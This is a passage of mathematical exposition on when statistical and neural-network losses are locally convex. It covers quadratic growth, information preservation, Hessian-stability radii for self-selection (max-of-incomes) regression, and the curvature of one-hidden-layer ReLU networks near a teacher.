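Dividing by t² and letting t shrink to zero gives vᵀ∇²L(θ*)v ≥ 2c. With c = 2α², every eigenvalue of the Hessian at θ*, which is also the Fisher information, is at least 4α². Kalavasis and colleagues use this argument to prove positive curvature at the true parameter of the occupation model.

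To bound α from below, it is enough to find, for each θ near the true parameter, one event whose probability under θ differs from its probability under the true parameter by at least α times the distance between the two parameters. This does not require second derivatives of the likelihood. Kalavasis and colleagues use the event that income falls below a threshold, for workers whose features make one occupation clearly the best paid.

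### How much the argument loses in the running example

In the running example, the excess loss at θ factorises:

½(θ² − 1)² = ½(θ + 1)² (θ − 1)².

For θ ≥ 0, the factor ½(θ + 1)² is at least ½, so quadratic growth with constant ½ holds on the whole half-line. This includes the interval from 0 to 0.577, where the loss is nonconvex, and the local maximum at θ = 0, where gradient descent does not move.

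The total variation between the distributions at θ and at θ* = 1 is 2Φ(|θ² − 1|/2) − 1. For each radius R in the table, the worst case occurs at the left end of the interval, θ = 1 − R.

| Radius R | Largest valid α | Growth constant from α (2α²) | True growth constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 0.798 | 1.27 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.757 | 1.15 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.585 | 0.68 | 1.13 |
| 1 | 0.383 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
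| 1.5 | 0.195 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both constants fall as the radius grows and reach zero at R = 2, where the ball touches the other minimum. As R approaches 0, α approaches √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, so the guaranteed curvature, 4α², approaches 8/π ≈ 2.55. The true curvature is 4, larger by a factor of π/2 ≈ 1.57.

This gap comes from step 1 of Pinsker's inequality. Two normals with the same variance differ most on the event that y falls on one side of the midpoint between their means, and this midpoint approaches 1 as θ does. The probability p that y exceeds 1 is Φ(θ² − 1), which equals ½ at θ* and has derivative 0.798 there. The Fisher information of a yes-or-no outcome is the squared derivative of its probability p, divided by p(1 − p), which here is 0.798²/0.25 ≈ 2.55. The bound 4α² is therefore exactly the curvature that remains if a learner sees only whether y exceeds 1. Step 2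 loses nothing in the limit, because p(1 − p) equals ¼ when p = ½.

The curvature can exceed 4α² by a factor much larger than π/2. For a smooth model and a small radius, the best α is half the smallest value of E|v·s| over unit directions v, where s is the score at θ*. So 4α² is the square of the average absolute score in the minimizing direction, while the curvature in that direction is the average squared score. The curvature is much larger than 4α² when most observations have a score near zero in that direction and a few have a large one.

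For example, suppose the learner in the running example sees y with probability q and a blank otherwise. The curvature at θ* is then 4q, but α is 0.798q and the bound is 2.55q². At q = 1%, the curvature is 0.04 and the bound is 0.000255. Sample sizes based on α can be similarly pessimistic. The guarantee in *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data* requires a number of samples proportional to 1/α⁴. If each sample is visible with probability 10% and blank otherwise, the ratio version gives α = 0.1, so the guarantee requires 10,000 times as many samples as with α = 1. But averaging the visible samples needs only about ten times as many as with complete data.

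### Does quadratic growth imply local convexity?

After deriving quadratic growth, Kalavasis and colleagues remark that "it does not imply global or even local convexity" of the loss. The remark is correct if "local" means the whole ball where growth holds, since in the running example the loss is nonconvex on part of the ball of radius 1 around θ* = 1. If "local" means some neighbourhood of θ*, however small, then whether the remark is correct depends on how smooth the loss is.

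Without enough smoothness, growth can hold while convexity fails at every scale. Let f(0) = 0 and, for x ≠ 0,

f(x) = x²(1 + ½ sin(2 ln|x|)).

The sine lies between −1 and 1, so f(x) ≥ ½x² everywhere. Write u = 2 ln|x|. Differentiating gives

f′(x) = x(2 + sin u + cos u) and f″(x) = 2 + 3 cos u − sin u.

Away from 0, the second derivative of f ranges from 2 − √10 ≈ −1.16 to 2 + √10 ≈ 5.16, and its values repeat each time |x| shrinks by a factor of e^π ≈ 23. It is negative for x between about 0.114 and 0.276, again between about 0.0049 and 0.0119, and so on toward zero, so every interval around 0 contains points of negative curvature. The argument that quadratic growth implies positive curvature does not apply because f′(x)/x keeps oscillating as x approaches 0, so f has no second derivative there.

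This function can be the loss of a well-specified model. Let y be normal with variance 1 and mean θ√(2 + sin(2 ln|θ|)), taken as 0 at θ = 0, and let θ* = 0. Half the squared mean equals f(θ), so the population loss is f(θ) plus a constant. The absolute value of the mean is at least |θ|, so the model is information preserving with α = 0.383 at radius 1. Without smoothness, information preservation does not imply local convexity either.

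Gradient descent with a learning rate of ¼ still converges to 0 on this loss from any starting point. The gradient is x times the factor 2 + sin u + cos u, which lies between 0.586 and 3.414, so it always points away from 0. Each step therefore multiplies x by a number between 0.146 and 0.854.

Quadratic growth alone does not guarantee that gradient descent started near a minimum will reach it. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (Rebjock and Boumal, 2024) gives the example 2x² + x² sin(1/√|x|), which is at least x² everywhere and has a continuous first derivative. Its oscillations speed up so much near 0 that the slope keeps changing sign, which creates other local minima arbitrarily close to 0. Gradient descent with small steps can stop at any of them.

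If the loss is twice continuously differentiable, as it is in the occupation model, quadratic growth with constant c makes every Hessian eigenvalue at θ* at least 2c. Because the Hessian is continuous, the loss is strongly convex in some ball around θ*, so the remark is wrong about small neighbourhoods in this case. When the minimisers form a continuum, Rebjock and Boumal prove the same lower bound at θ* for directions perpendicular to the continuum.

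The size of that ball is a separate matter. For any ε > 0, consider the infinitely differentiable function

f(x) = x² + 3ε²(1 − cos(x/ε)).

For every ε > 0, the function f(x) = x² + 3ε²(1 − cos(x/ε)) is at least x² everywhere, and its only critical point is the minimum at 0, where its curvature is 5. But its second derivative, 2 + 3 cos(x/ε), first turns negative at a distance of about 2.3ε from 0. The convex region around the minimum therefore has a radius of about 0.023 when ε = 0.01, and the radius shrinks to zero with ε. The third derivative reaches 3/ε, so the curvature changes faster as ε shrinks. A lower bound on the radius therefore needs a limit on how fast the Hessian changes, as well as positive curvature at θ*.

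## How large is the region in which the loss is convex?

Positive curvature at θ* keeps the loss convex until the Hessian has changed enough to cancel it. Let μ be the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at θ*, and suppose that the Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance:

‖∇²L(θ) − ∇²L(θ*)‖ ≤ M‖θ − θ*‖.

The norm of a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, so M limits the change in curvature in every direction at once. For any unit vector v,

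vᵀ∇²L(θ)v ≥ μ − M‖θ − θ*‖.

The loss is therefore convex within distance μ/M of θ*, and its curvature is at least μ/2 within distance μ/(2M). For each claim, the bound on the change in the Hessian only has to hold within the stated distance.

The function x² + 3ε²(1 − cos(x/ε)) has second derivative μ = 5 at its minimum, x = 0, and its second derivative has Lipschitz constant M = 3/ε. The bound μ/M therefore guarantees convexity within about 1.67ε of the minimum, while the true radius is about 2.30ε. Both radii are proportional to ε, so the guaranteed radius is too small only by a constant factor.

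### The certified radius in the running example

The second derivative of the loss, 6θ² − 2, equals 4 at θ* = 1. It changes at the rate 12θ, which is at most 12 between 0 and 1. With μ = 4 and M = 12, the argument shows that the loss is convex for a distance of at least 1/3 from θ* towards zero. The true distance is 0.423. The bound is smaller because it is calculated using the maximum rate, M, throughout, while the actual rate falls from 12 at θ = 1 to 6.9 at the edge of the convex region. The argument also shows that the curvature is at least 2 within 1/6 of θ*, and the true distance is 0.184.

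A ball around θ* extends in both directions, and the Hessian changes faster above θ = 1. The curvature only rises there, so the loss stays convex, but M measures the size of a change and ignores its sign. A value of M that covers both sides gives a radius of 0.291. A weaker lower bound on μ shrinks the radius further. Information preservation guarantees a curvature of only 2.55 at θ*, and dividing that by 12 gives a radius of 0.212.

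| Basis for the radius | Radius |
|---|---|
| Exact second derivative | 0.423 |
| μ = 4, M = 12 (towards zero only) | 0.333 |
| μ = 4, M valid on both sides | 0.291 |
| μ = 2.55 from information preservation, M = 12 (towards zero only) | 0.212 |

### Why the radius should not shrink with the dimension

In a model with d input features, a crude bound on M usually grows as a power of d, because the squared length of a random input vector is about d. The certified radius then shrinks as a power of 1/d. Such a result can be correct but of little use, because another method must first find a starting point inside the small ball.

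The running time and number of samples needed for that first step depend heavily on the radius. *Sample-Efficient Linear Regression with Self-Selection Bias* (Gaitonde and Mossel, 2024) gives an algorithm for the occupation model that finds each of the k vectors to within ε. Its running time is a polynomial in d, k and 1/ε plus a term of order (log k/ε)^O(k). If the radius is 1/d, ε must be that small too, and the second term then contains d to a power proportional to k. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, d^k alone is 10³⁰. If ε depends only on k, d appears only in the polynomial. The number of samples grows as d times a power of 1/ε, so a radius of 1/d also increases the power of d in the sample size.

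Kalavasis and colleagues therefore looked for a convex region in the occupation model whose radius does not depend on d at all.

### Regression when only the largest outcome is visible

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues introduced this version of the model, called linear regression with self-selection bias, in *What Makes A Good Fisherman?* (2022). The features x are standard normal in d dimensions, and occupation i would pay zᵢ = x·wᵢ* + ξᵢ, where the ξᵢ are independent normal noise with variance 1. The analyst sees only x and y = max(z₁, …, z_k). The true parameter is the d × k matrix W* whose columns are wᵢ*. The distance between W and W* is the Frobenius norm ‖W − W*‖, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries.

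The same mathematics applies to the housing market model that Fair and Jaffee proposed in 1972, in which the analyst observes the smaller of supply and demand without knowing which it is. Reversing all the signs turns this minimum into a maximum.

Two constants describe how hard an instance is:

- the separation c, for which ‖wᵢ*‖² ≥ c + |wᵢ*·wⱼ*| whenever i ≠ j;
- the bound C, for which ‖wᵢ*‖ ≤ C for every i.

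The proof takes c ≤ 1 and C ≥ 1. The separation condition excludes occupations that rarely pay the most. Suppose, for example, that w₃* is the average of w₁* and w₂*. Expected pay in occupation 3 then always lies between expected pay in occupations 1 and 2, so a worker chooses occupation 3 only because of noise. Such a w₃* violates the separation condition because ‖w₃*‖² is the average of w₃*·w₁* and w₃*·w₂*, so it cannot exceed both.

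In the language of coarse data, the exact data are the potential incomes z = (z₁, …, z_k). Given x, they are normal with mean m = Wᵀx and identity covariance, and an observed income y corresponds to the cell

P_y = {z : the largest zᵢ equals y}.

With two occupations, the cell is an L shape made of two half-lines, one running down and one left from the corner (y, y). With three occupations, it consists of three quarter-planes that meet like the faces at the corner of a box. These cells are not convex. For example, the points (3, 1) and (1, 3) both have a maximum of 3, but their midpoint (2, 2) has a maximum of 2.

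### The Hessian as one minus a conditional variance

For a single worker, the negative log-likelihood is, up to a constant,

−log ∫ exp(−½‖z − m‖²) dz = ½‖m‖² − log ∫ exp(z·m) exp(−½‖z‖²) dz,

with both integrals taken over the cell P_y. The last integral is a moment generating function. The first derivative of its logarithm with respect to m is the mean of z inside the cell, and the second derivative is the covariance of z inside the cell. The Hessian with respect to m is therefore

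I − Cov(z | z ∈ P_y).

Moving W in a direction V, where V is a d × k matrix of norm 1, moves m by h = Vᵀx per unit of distance. The average of ‖h‖² over workers is 1, because the features have identity covariance. So the curvature of the population loss in direction V is

1 − E[Var(h·z | z ∈ P_y)].

The variance within each cell is computed as if the candidate W were correct, while x and y come from the true W*. At W = W* the two agree, so the law of total variance splits the variance of h·z into the average variance within cells and the variance between cell means. The curvature equals the variance between cell means, which cannot be negative and measures how well the analyst can predict h·z from the observed income. Away from W* this split fails, and the average variance within cells can exceed 1.

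### Convex cells make the loss convex everywhere

When the cells are convex, the loss has no negative curvature, because conditioning a normal distribution on a convex set never increases its variance. Fotakis and colleagues derived this variance bound from an inequality of Hargé, which is related to the Brascamp-Lieb inequality.

*Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions* (2025) gives a short derivation of the relevant bound from Brascamp-Lieb. Write a density as a constant times exp(−ψ), and suppose that every eigenvalue of the Hessian of ψ is at least b everywhere. For a linear function v·z with ‖v‖ = 1, the Brascamp-Lieb inequality then says that

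Var(v·z) ≤ vᵀ E[(∇²ψ(z))⁻¹] v ≤ 1/b.

For a normal distribution with identity covariance, ψ is ½‖z − m‖² and b = 1. Conditioning on a set adds a penalty to ψ that is zero inside the set and infinite outside. If the set is convex, so is the penalty, and adding a convex penalty cannot reduce the curvature of ψ. The bound b = 1 therefore still holds, and the variance in every direction is at most 1. The penalty is not differentiable at the boundary of the set, but it is the limit of increasing multiples of the squared distance to the set, which are convex and finite.

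*Testing Convex Truncation* (2023) states the inequality directly for a normal density multiplied by exp(−V) with V convex. It also quotes a one-dimensional version by Vempala, in which the variance equals 1 only if the factor multiplying the normal density is constant. Kalavasis and colleagues rely on that equality case for the slab result in *Mean Estimation from Coarse Data*.

The effect of the shape is visible in one dimension. Conditioning a standard normal variable on lying in the negative half-line lowers its variance from 1 to 0.36. Conditioning it on being at least 1 in absolute value, which leaves two separate pieces, raises its variance to 2.53.

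Another proof does not mention variances. The probability of a cell P under a normal distribution with mean m is

∫ 1_P(z) φ(z − m) dz,

where 1_P is 1 inside the cell and 0 outside, and φ is the standard normal density. If P is convex, the logarithm of the integrand is concave in z and m jointly. The Prékopa-Leindler inequality implies that integrating over z preserves this property. The logarithm of the probability is then concave in m, which makes the negative log-likelihood convex.

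Both proofs apply to each observation separately, so the loss is convex for any sample, whatever distribution produced it. The argument at θ* is much weaker because it requires averaging over data from the true distribution.

Kalavasis and colleagues apply the result to a model of market friction that goes back to Rosett. An investor wants to change a bond holding in proportion to the change in the bond's yield, plus noise, but does not trade when the desired change is too small to justify the transaction costs. When no trade is recorded, the analyst knows only that the desired change lay in some interval. Every cell is an interval or a point, so the loss is convex over all values of the regression coefficients.

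The occupation model would also have a convex loss if the analyst knew each worker's occupation, a setting that *What Makes A Good Fisherman?* calls the known-index model. Observing that occupation i paid y restricts z to the set where zᵢ = y and the other incomes are at most y, which is one face of the L-shaped cell and is convex. The original loss is nonconvex only because the occupation label is missing, so that observing y restricts z to the union of all k faces, which is not convex.

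### What goes wrong with L-shaped cells

If a worker has two potential incomes, each with mean 0 under the candidate parameter, and the analyst observes y = 3, then either the first income is 3 and the second is roughly standard normal, or the reverse. The difference z₁ − z₂ is near 3 in one case and near −3 in the other. The variance inside the cell along the unit direction (1, −1)/√2 is 5.0, so this observation contributes a curvature of −4.0 in that direction. For these means, the variance exceeds 1 whenever y is above 0.84.

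Averaging over y removes the negative curvature if the candidate means are correct, but not in general. The table gives the curvature in the same direction for a worker with two occupations.

| True mean incomes | Candidate mean incomes | Average variance within cells | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 and −2 | 0 and 0 | 3.1 | −2.1 |

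When the true means are both 0, the curvature is exactly zero. Exchanging the two incomes leaves y unchanged, so y cannot help predict the sign of z₁ − z₂, and such workers provide no first-order information about which occupation pays more. When the true means are 2 and −2, the first income is almost always the larger, so the analyst effectively observes it directly and the curvature is positive. The curvature is strongly negative if the true means are still 2 and −2 but the candidate sets both to 0, because under that candidate a typical income of about 2 is equally likely to have come from either occupation.

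Variance reduction therefore cannot prove convexity here, even near W*. Kalavasis and colleagues instead used curvature over stability, obtaining μ from information preservation and M from a direct bound on the conditional variances.

### The event behind information preservation

If information preservation holds with constant α, every eigenvalue of the Hessian at W* is at least 4α². The lower bound on α comes from workers with one clearly dominant occupation, for whom the L-shaped cell behaves almost like a single convex face. The argument for a candidate W close to W* has four steps.

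1. Let i be the occupation whose vector differs most between W and W*. Its vector accounts for at least a fraction 1/√k of the total distance, so ‖wᵢ − wᵢ*‖ ≥ ‖W − W*‖/√k.
2. Consider only workers whose expected pay in occupation i is close to a high level T, of order (C/c)⁸√log(k/c), and whose expected pay in every other occupation is lower by a fixed fraction of T. These conditions must hold under both W and W*. Where wᵢ and wᵢ* point in different directions, the workers' features must also lie in a chosen range along a second axis, perpendicular to one of the two vectors. This ensures that the effect of a change in the vector's length and the effect of a change in its direction do not cancel.
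3. For each of these workers, compare the probability that y falls below a threshold. The threshold is the worker's expected pay in occupation i under W or under W*, whichever is lower. Given x, the potential incomes are independent, so the probability that all of them fall below the threshold is a product of k probabilities. For the occupations other than i, the probabilities are each at least 1 − 1/k⁴ and hardly change between W and W*. The probability for occupation i changes in proportion to the distance between the vectors. The product therefore changes by at least ¼‖wᵢ − wᵢ*‖.
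4. Let p be the proportion of workers who satisfy the conditions in step 2. The total variation distance over all workers is at least p times the distance among these workers.

Combining the steps gives

TV ≥ (p/4)‖wᵢ − wᵢ*‖ ≥ (p/(4√k))‖W − W*‖,

so α can be p/(4√k).

The level T has to grow with √log k because small changes in the other k − 1 probabilities could otherwise add up to a large one. Each probability is sensitive to its occupation's expected pay only through the tail of a normal distribution, which falls off as exp(−g²/2) for a gap g. When the gap is of order √log k, each contribution is smaller than a power of 1/k, so their sum stays small.

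The price of a high T is a small p. Expected pay x·wᵢ is normal across workers, with standard deviation ‖wᵢ‖. Separation makes this at least about √c, and the proof uses the looser lower bound of about c. The chance that expected pay reaches T is then at least roughly the exponential of −T²/c², up to a constant in the exponent. Since T² contains (C/c)¹⁶ and 1/c² is at most (C/c)², the resulting bound is

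p ≥ (c/k)^O((C/c)¹⁸).

Restricting attention to these workers is valid for total variation, because including the remaining workers cannot make two distributions more alike than they are on this subset. The restriction would not work for the Hessian, because the remaining workers make up almost the whole population and their average curvature may be negative away from W*. The event can therefore establish how strongly the loss curves at W*, but showing how far from W* that curvature extends requires a separate argument.

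### How fast the Hessian changes

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for every W within distance 1 of W*,

‖∇²L(W) − ∇²L(W*)‖ ≤ K C³ k^(9/2) ‖W − W*‖,

where K is a constant that depends on none of d, k, c and C. An anonymous reviewer found an error in an earlier proof of the underlying covariance bound, and in the proof of the threshold comparison. The constants here come from the corrected version.

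The proof begins with one worker and one observed income. Move the parameter from W* in a fixed direction V of norm 1, so that after a distance u it is W* + uV. The mean of z shifts by uh, with h = Vᵀx as before. Inside the cell this multiplies the density of z by exp(u h·z), apart from normalisation. Differentiating any average under this density gives a covariance with h·z. For the variance along a unit vector a, the result is

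d/du Var(a·z) = Cov((a·z − E[a·z])², h·z),

with every moment taken inside the cell. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the right-hand side by the square root of a fourth moment times a variance.

These moments are easy to control even though the cell is nonconvex. The cell divides into its k faces. On each face, one coordinate equals y and the others are independent normal variables restricted to values below y. The moments over the whole cell are averages over the faces, and so cannot exceed the largest value on any face. Let B be 1 plus |y| plus the largest expected income, in absolute value, that any occupation offers this worker along the path. Moving a distance t then changes the covariance matrix inside the cell by at most

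√96 · t · k^(3/2) · ‖Vᵀx‖ · B³.

The next step is to average over workers. In one worker's Hessian, the covariance matrix appears in a product with xxᵀ. The largest eigenvalue of xxᵀ is ‖x‖², which is about the dimension d, even though the average of xxᵀ over workers is the identity matrix. Bounding each worker's Hessian separately and then averaging the bounds would therefore leave a factor of d.

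The remedy is to average before taking the norm. The bound on the covariance depends on x only through the expected incomes and Vᵀx, and hence through the products of x with the columns of W* and V. These 2k columns span a space of at most 2k dimensions. The vector x is the sum of its projection X on this space and a remainder Y, which are independent because x is standard normal. The average of YYᵀ is an identity matrix, whatever the number of dimensions, so the directions outside the span contribute only the average of the covariance bound. Inside the span, X affects both the covariance bound and XXᵀ, but it has at most 2k coordinates. With d = 1,000 and k = 3, the calculation involves the moments of a normal vector with at most six coordinates instead of 1,000.

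The powers of k and C follow from counting factors of ‖X‖. The term ‖Vᵀx‖ contributes one factor, B³ up to three, and XXᵀ two, for a total of up to six. The sixth moment of ‖X‖ is at most 48k³, and multiplying it by the k^(3/2) from the covariance bound gives k^(9/2). The factor C³ comes from B³, because expected incomes scale with the lengths of the vectors.

This step relies on the features being normal. For a general distribution with identity covariance, X and Y would be uncorrelated but could still depend on each other, so averaging YYᵀ separately would not be valid.

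### The radius and its hidden constants

With μ = 4α² and M = K C³ k^(9/2), the distance μ/(2M) gives the radius

r = min{1, 2α²/(K C³ k^(9/2))}.

The 1 appears because the Hessian stability bound covers only distances up to 1. Within r of W*, the Hessian keeps at least half of its guaranteed curvature, so all its eigenvalues are at least 2α². Neither r nor 2α² depends on d. Kalavasis and colleagues also show that stochastic gradient descent recovers the vectors if it starts well inside this ball.

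They describe the radius as polynomial in 1/k. That description treats c and C as constants, because the proof gives

α = (c/(ek))^O((C/c)¹⁸).

For fixed c and C, the guaranteed radius is a fixed power of 1/k, but the exponent can be enormous. Even in the easiest case, where the vectors are perpendicular and have length 1 (so c = C = 1), the explicit constants in the proof give an exponent above 10⁸. With only two occupations, the radius is smaller than 10 to the power −10⁸, far smaller than any positive number a computer's ordinary arithmetic can represent. If C/c doubles, (C/c)¹⁸ grows by a factor of 262,144.

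The theorem shows that the radius does not have to shrink as the dimension grows, but it gives almost no information about how large the radius is in practice. The true convex region may be far larger than the theorem guarantees, because the proof takes all its curvature from an extremely rare group of workers. The worker in the table with mean incomes of 2 and −2 also contributes a curvature of 0.5 in a direction where the L-shape causes trouble.

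Some dependence of this kind on c and C is unavoidable. Gaitonde and Mossel show that when there are many occupations, the probability that a given occupation pays best can be exponentially small in the size of the vectors and the inverse of their separation. An analyst learns little about an occupation that almost never determines the observed income. Kalavasis and colleagues cite Gaitonde and Mossel's example as proof that any method may need at least k^Ω(C⁴/c²) samples, where Ω hides a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent is far from one of order (C/c)¹⁸, and a better proof might close part of the gap.

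A related model adds the noise after taking the maximum, so that y = max(x·w₁*, …, x·w_k*) + η. The features alone then determine which occupation attains the maximum. Gaitonde and Mossel report that earlier work on this model also proved fast local convergence when starting within a distance polynomial in 1/k of the true parameter, again with the separation and the bound held fixed.

Quadratic growth in the occupation model holds on a much larger ball than the one where the proof establishes convexity. For fixed c and C, the radius for growth shrinks only as 1/√log k. With two perpendicular unit vectors it is about 10⁻⁹, still far larger than the guaranteed radius for convexity. W* is the only minimiser in the larger ball, but outside the smaller ball the proof does not rule out negative curvature or other points where the gradient vanishes.

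## Is the loss of a neural network convex near a teacher of the same size?

For a network with one hidden layer, the population loss is strongly convex in some neighbourhood of a same-size teacher if the inputs are normally distributed, the outgoing weights are fixed, the teacher's weight vectors are linearly independent, and each neuron's activation function σ is nonlinear enough. The curvature at the teacher is fairly easy to calculate, but the size of the neighbourhood is harder, and the known guarantees are probably far from tight.

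### When the neurons' changes cancel

The teacher computes f(x; W*) = Σ vᵢ σ(wᵢ*·x), where x is standard normal in d dimensions and the sum runs over k ≤ d neurons. The student has the same form and outgoing weights vᵢ, and learns only the incoming weight vectors, which are the columns of W. The population loss is ½E[(f(x; W) − f(x; W*))²].

Start the student at the teacher and move each neuron's weights by a small vector aᵢ. To first order, the output on input x changes by

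Σ vᵢ σ′(wᵢ*·x)(aᵢ·x).

The prediction error at the teacher is zero, so only the Gauss-Newton term of the Hessian is left. If the vectors aᵢ together have length 1, the curvature in that direction is

E[(Σ vᵢ σ′(wᵢ*·x)(aᵢ·x))²],

as Zhong, Song and colleagues wrote in *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2017). The Hessian is positive definite unless some combination of changes cancels on almost every input.

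Such combinations exist for simple activations. If σ(z) = z and the outgoing weights are 1, adding a vector a to one neuron's weights and subtracting it from another's leaves the output unchanged. If σ(z) = z², the first-order changes in the output cancel when w₁ moves in the direction of w₂ and w₂ moves in the direction of −w₁. This is the start of a rotation, which preserves (w₁·x)² + (w₂·x)².

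With ReLU, σ′ is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron is active on half of all inputs, and the loss has curvature ½ in every direction. With several neurons, opposite changes to their weights cancel on inputs where the neurons are active together, so the curvature along such changes depends on how often the neurons are active separately.

### A ReLU teacher with perpendicular neurons

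Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, studied ReLU networks with all outgoing weights fixed at 1 and a teacher with k perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. Fixing the outgoing weights removes the continuous families of minima that come from rescaling a neuron. Safran et al. proved that the loss of a student of the same size then has exactly k! global minima, all isolated, which are the reorderings of the teacher's neurons.

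The proof compares the student and teacher on a few inputs, using coordinates in which the teacher's vectors are the first k axes, e₁, …, e_k. On −eⱼ the teacher outputs 0, so no student weight can be negative. On eⱼ it outputs 1, so the student's weights on coordinate j add up to 1. If one student neuron had positive weights p and q on coordinates 1 and 2, then on the input (1, −p/q, 0, …) the teacher would output 1, but this neuron would output 0 and the others at most 1 − p in total. Each student neuron must therefore lie along a single axis, and since each of the k axes needs at least one of the k neurons, each axis has exactly one.

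Safran and colleagues showed that every eigenvalue of the Hessian at each of these minima is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091. An example with two neurons shows where this number comes from. If the first neuron's weight vector moves by t(e₁ + e₂)/2 and the second's moves by the opposite amount, the total distance moved is t.

- If x₁ and x₂ are both positive, both neurons are active and their changes cancel.
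- If both are negative, neither neuron is active.
- If exactly one is positive, which happens for half of all inputs, only one neuron's output changes. The size of the change is t/2 times the difference between |x₁| and |x₂|, because x₁ and x₂ have opposite signs.

The average of (|x₁| − |x₂|)² is 2 − 4/π. The curvature is therefore ½ × ¼ × (2 − 4/π) = 1/4 − 1/(2π). The output barely changes in this direction because of two cancellations, one between the neurons and one between the input coordinates.

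The same calculation works for two unit vectors at any angle γ. The smallest eigenvalue is then

(γ − sin γ)/(2π),

with γ in radians. For a right angle this is 0.091 again. For small angles it is about γ³/(12π), which is tiny, because two neurons that point in nearly the same direction are active on nearly the same inputs.

For k perpendicular neurons, Safran and colleagues split the Hessian into two matrices whose smallest eigenvalues are 1/4 and −1/(2π). The sum of these eigenvalues, 1/4 − 1/(2π), is a tight lower bound on the Hessian's eigenvalues and does not depend on k or d. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Analytic Characterization of the Hessian in Shallow ReLU Models*, calculated the whole spectrum for d = k ≥ 6 and found that this value occurs as an eigenvalue exactly k(k − 1)/2 times, once for each pair of neurons. With 100 neurons, that is 4,950 of the 10,000 eigenvalues. The largest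 eigenvalue grows roughly as k/4 and is about 26 for 100 neurons.

Positive curvature does not show that a student has found the teacher. Arjevani and Field analysed local minima with a higher loss than the teacher's, and all the Hessian eigenvalues are positive there too. At one family of these minima, the loss approaches ½ − 1/π ≈ 0.18 as k grows, while the Hessian spectrum approaches the spectrum at the teacher. In a wide network, it is therefore almost impossible to tell these minima from the teacher by the Hessian alone.

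### How far the convexity extends

Safran and colleagues get the neighbourhood from the continuity of the eigenvalues, so their theorem does not say how far it extends.

Their formula for the Hessian away from the teacher does give the answer for a single neuron. If the teacher's vector has length 1 and the student's vector w makes an angle γ with it, the smallest eigenvalue is

½ − sin γ/(π‖w‖).

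The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative when w is shorter than (2/π) sin γ, where γ is the angle between w and the teacher's vector, which has length 1. In any plane containing the teacher's vector, these points fill two discs of diameter 2/π that touch at the origin. The distance from the teacher to the nearest disc is √(1 + 1/π²) − 1/π ≈ 0.73, so the loss is convex within about 0.73 of a single ReLU teacher in every dimension from two upwards.

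With two or more perpendicular neurons, the radius of convexity is at most 0.56. Swapping two of the teacher's neurons gives another global minimum at distance 2. Along the straight line between the two minima, the loss is symmetric about the midpoint, so its slope there is zero. Since the loss rises from the first minimum, it must start to bend downwards before the midpoint. Calculation shows that its second derivative along the line turns negative at a distance of 0.56. The other neurons match the teacher throughout, so this limit is the same for any k. The radius could be smaller, because the loss could stop being convex sooner in some other direction.

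### Explicit neighbourhoods for squared loss

Three years before Safran and colleagues, Zhong and colleagues had proved a theorem with an explicit radius, for many activations and for teachers whose vectors need not be perpendicular. They assumed noise-free labels and known outgoing weights, and required three properties of the activation:

- σ never decreases, and its slope grows no faster than a power of |z|;
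- a number ρ, which measures how nonlinear σ is, is positive;
- σ either has a bounded second derivative or consists of finitely many straight pieces.

One candidate for ρ is the variance left over after fitting the best straight line in z to σ′(sz), where z is a standard normal variable and s is a scale set by the teacher's weights. The same procedure applied to zσ′(sz) gives a second candidate. The definition includes a third quantity, but the lower bound on the curvature needs only these two.

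For ReLU, σ′ is a step with variance 1/4. The straight line accounts for 1/(2π) of that, leaving 1/4 − 1/(2π). The second candidate has the same value, so ρ = 1/4 − 1/(2π), which Safran and colleagues later found for perpendicular neurons. For σ(z) = z², σ′ is a straight line, so nothing is left over and ρ = 0. This is the case in which a rotation leaves the output unchanged.

ReLU, leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope for negative inputs), squared ReLU, the sigmoid and tanh all have positive ρ. For S-shaped activations, though, ρ depends heavily on the scale of the weights. Zhong and colleagues give an example in which ρ is 0.049 at scale 1 but only 0.00018 at scale 0.1 and 0.00005 at scale 10. With very small weights, most inputs fall where the S is almost straight, and with very large weights, most fall where it is flat.

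The teacher's weights also enter through the singular values s₁ ≥ … ≥ s_k of W*, which are all 1 when the neurons are perpendicular and have length 1. Two quantities measure how far the teacher is from that case:

κ = s₁/s_k and λ = (s₁ s₂ ⋯ s_k)/s_kᵏ.

If the outgoing weights are 1 or −1, the smallest eigenvalue at the teacher is at least ρ/(κ²λ). The curvature is the average of a square, which is hard to calculate when the teacher's vectors are not perpendicular, because the numbers wᵢ*·x are then correlated. But their joint density is everywhere at least 1/λ times that of independent normal variables with standard deviation s_k. Replacing the density by a smaller one can only lower the average, so the comparison gives a lower bound with the factor λ. The average over independent variables is easier to calculate, and the factor κ² comes from the change of coordinates.

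The two-neuron ReLU formula allows a check on this bound.

| Angle between the two neurons | Exact smallest eigenvalue | Bound ρ/(κ²λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| 45° | 0.0125 | 0.0065 |
| 30° | 0.0038 | 0.0017 |
| 10° | 0.00014 | 0.00006 |

For two neurons, the bound is too small by at most a factor of about 2.3, so its dependence on κ and λ is essentially right. The bound may be far too small when there are many neurons. For example, if 50 singular values are evenly spaced between 1 and 2, κ is only 2 but λ is about 230 million. We can't tell from the two-neuron case whether the curvature really falls that far.

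Zhong and colleagues get a radius by comparing this curvature with the change in the Hessian, as in the occupation model. For a ReLU teacher with outgoing weights of 1 or −1, the radius is a constant times s₁/(k²κ⁵λ²). The same argument would give a larger radius for smooth activations, with κ²λ and k raised to roughly half these powers, but the theorem states the smaller radius for both types of activation. The required number of samples is proportional to d, apart from powers of log d.

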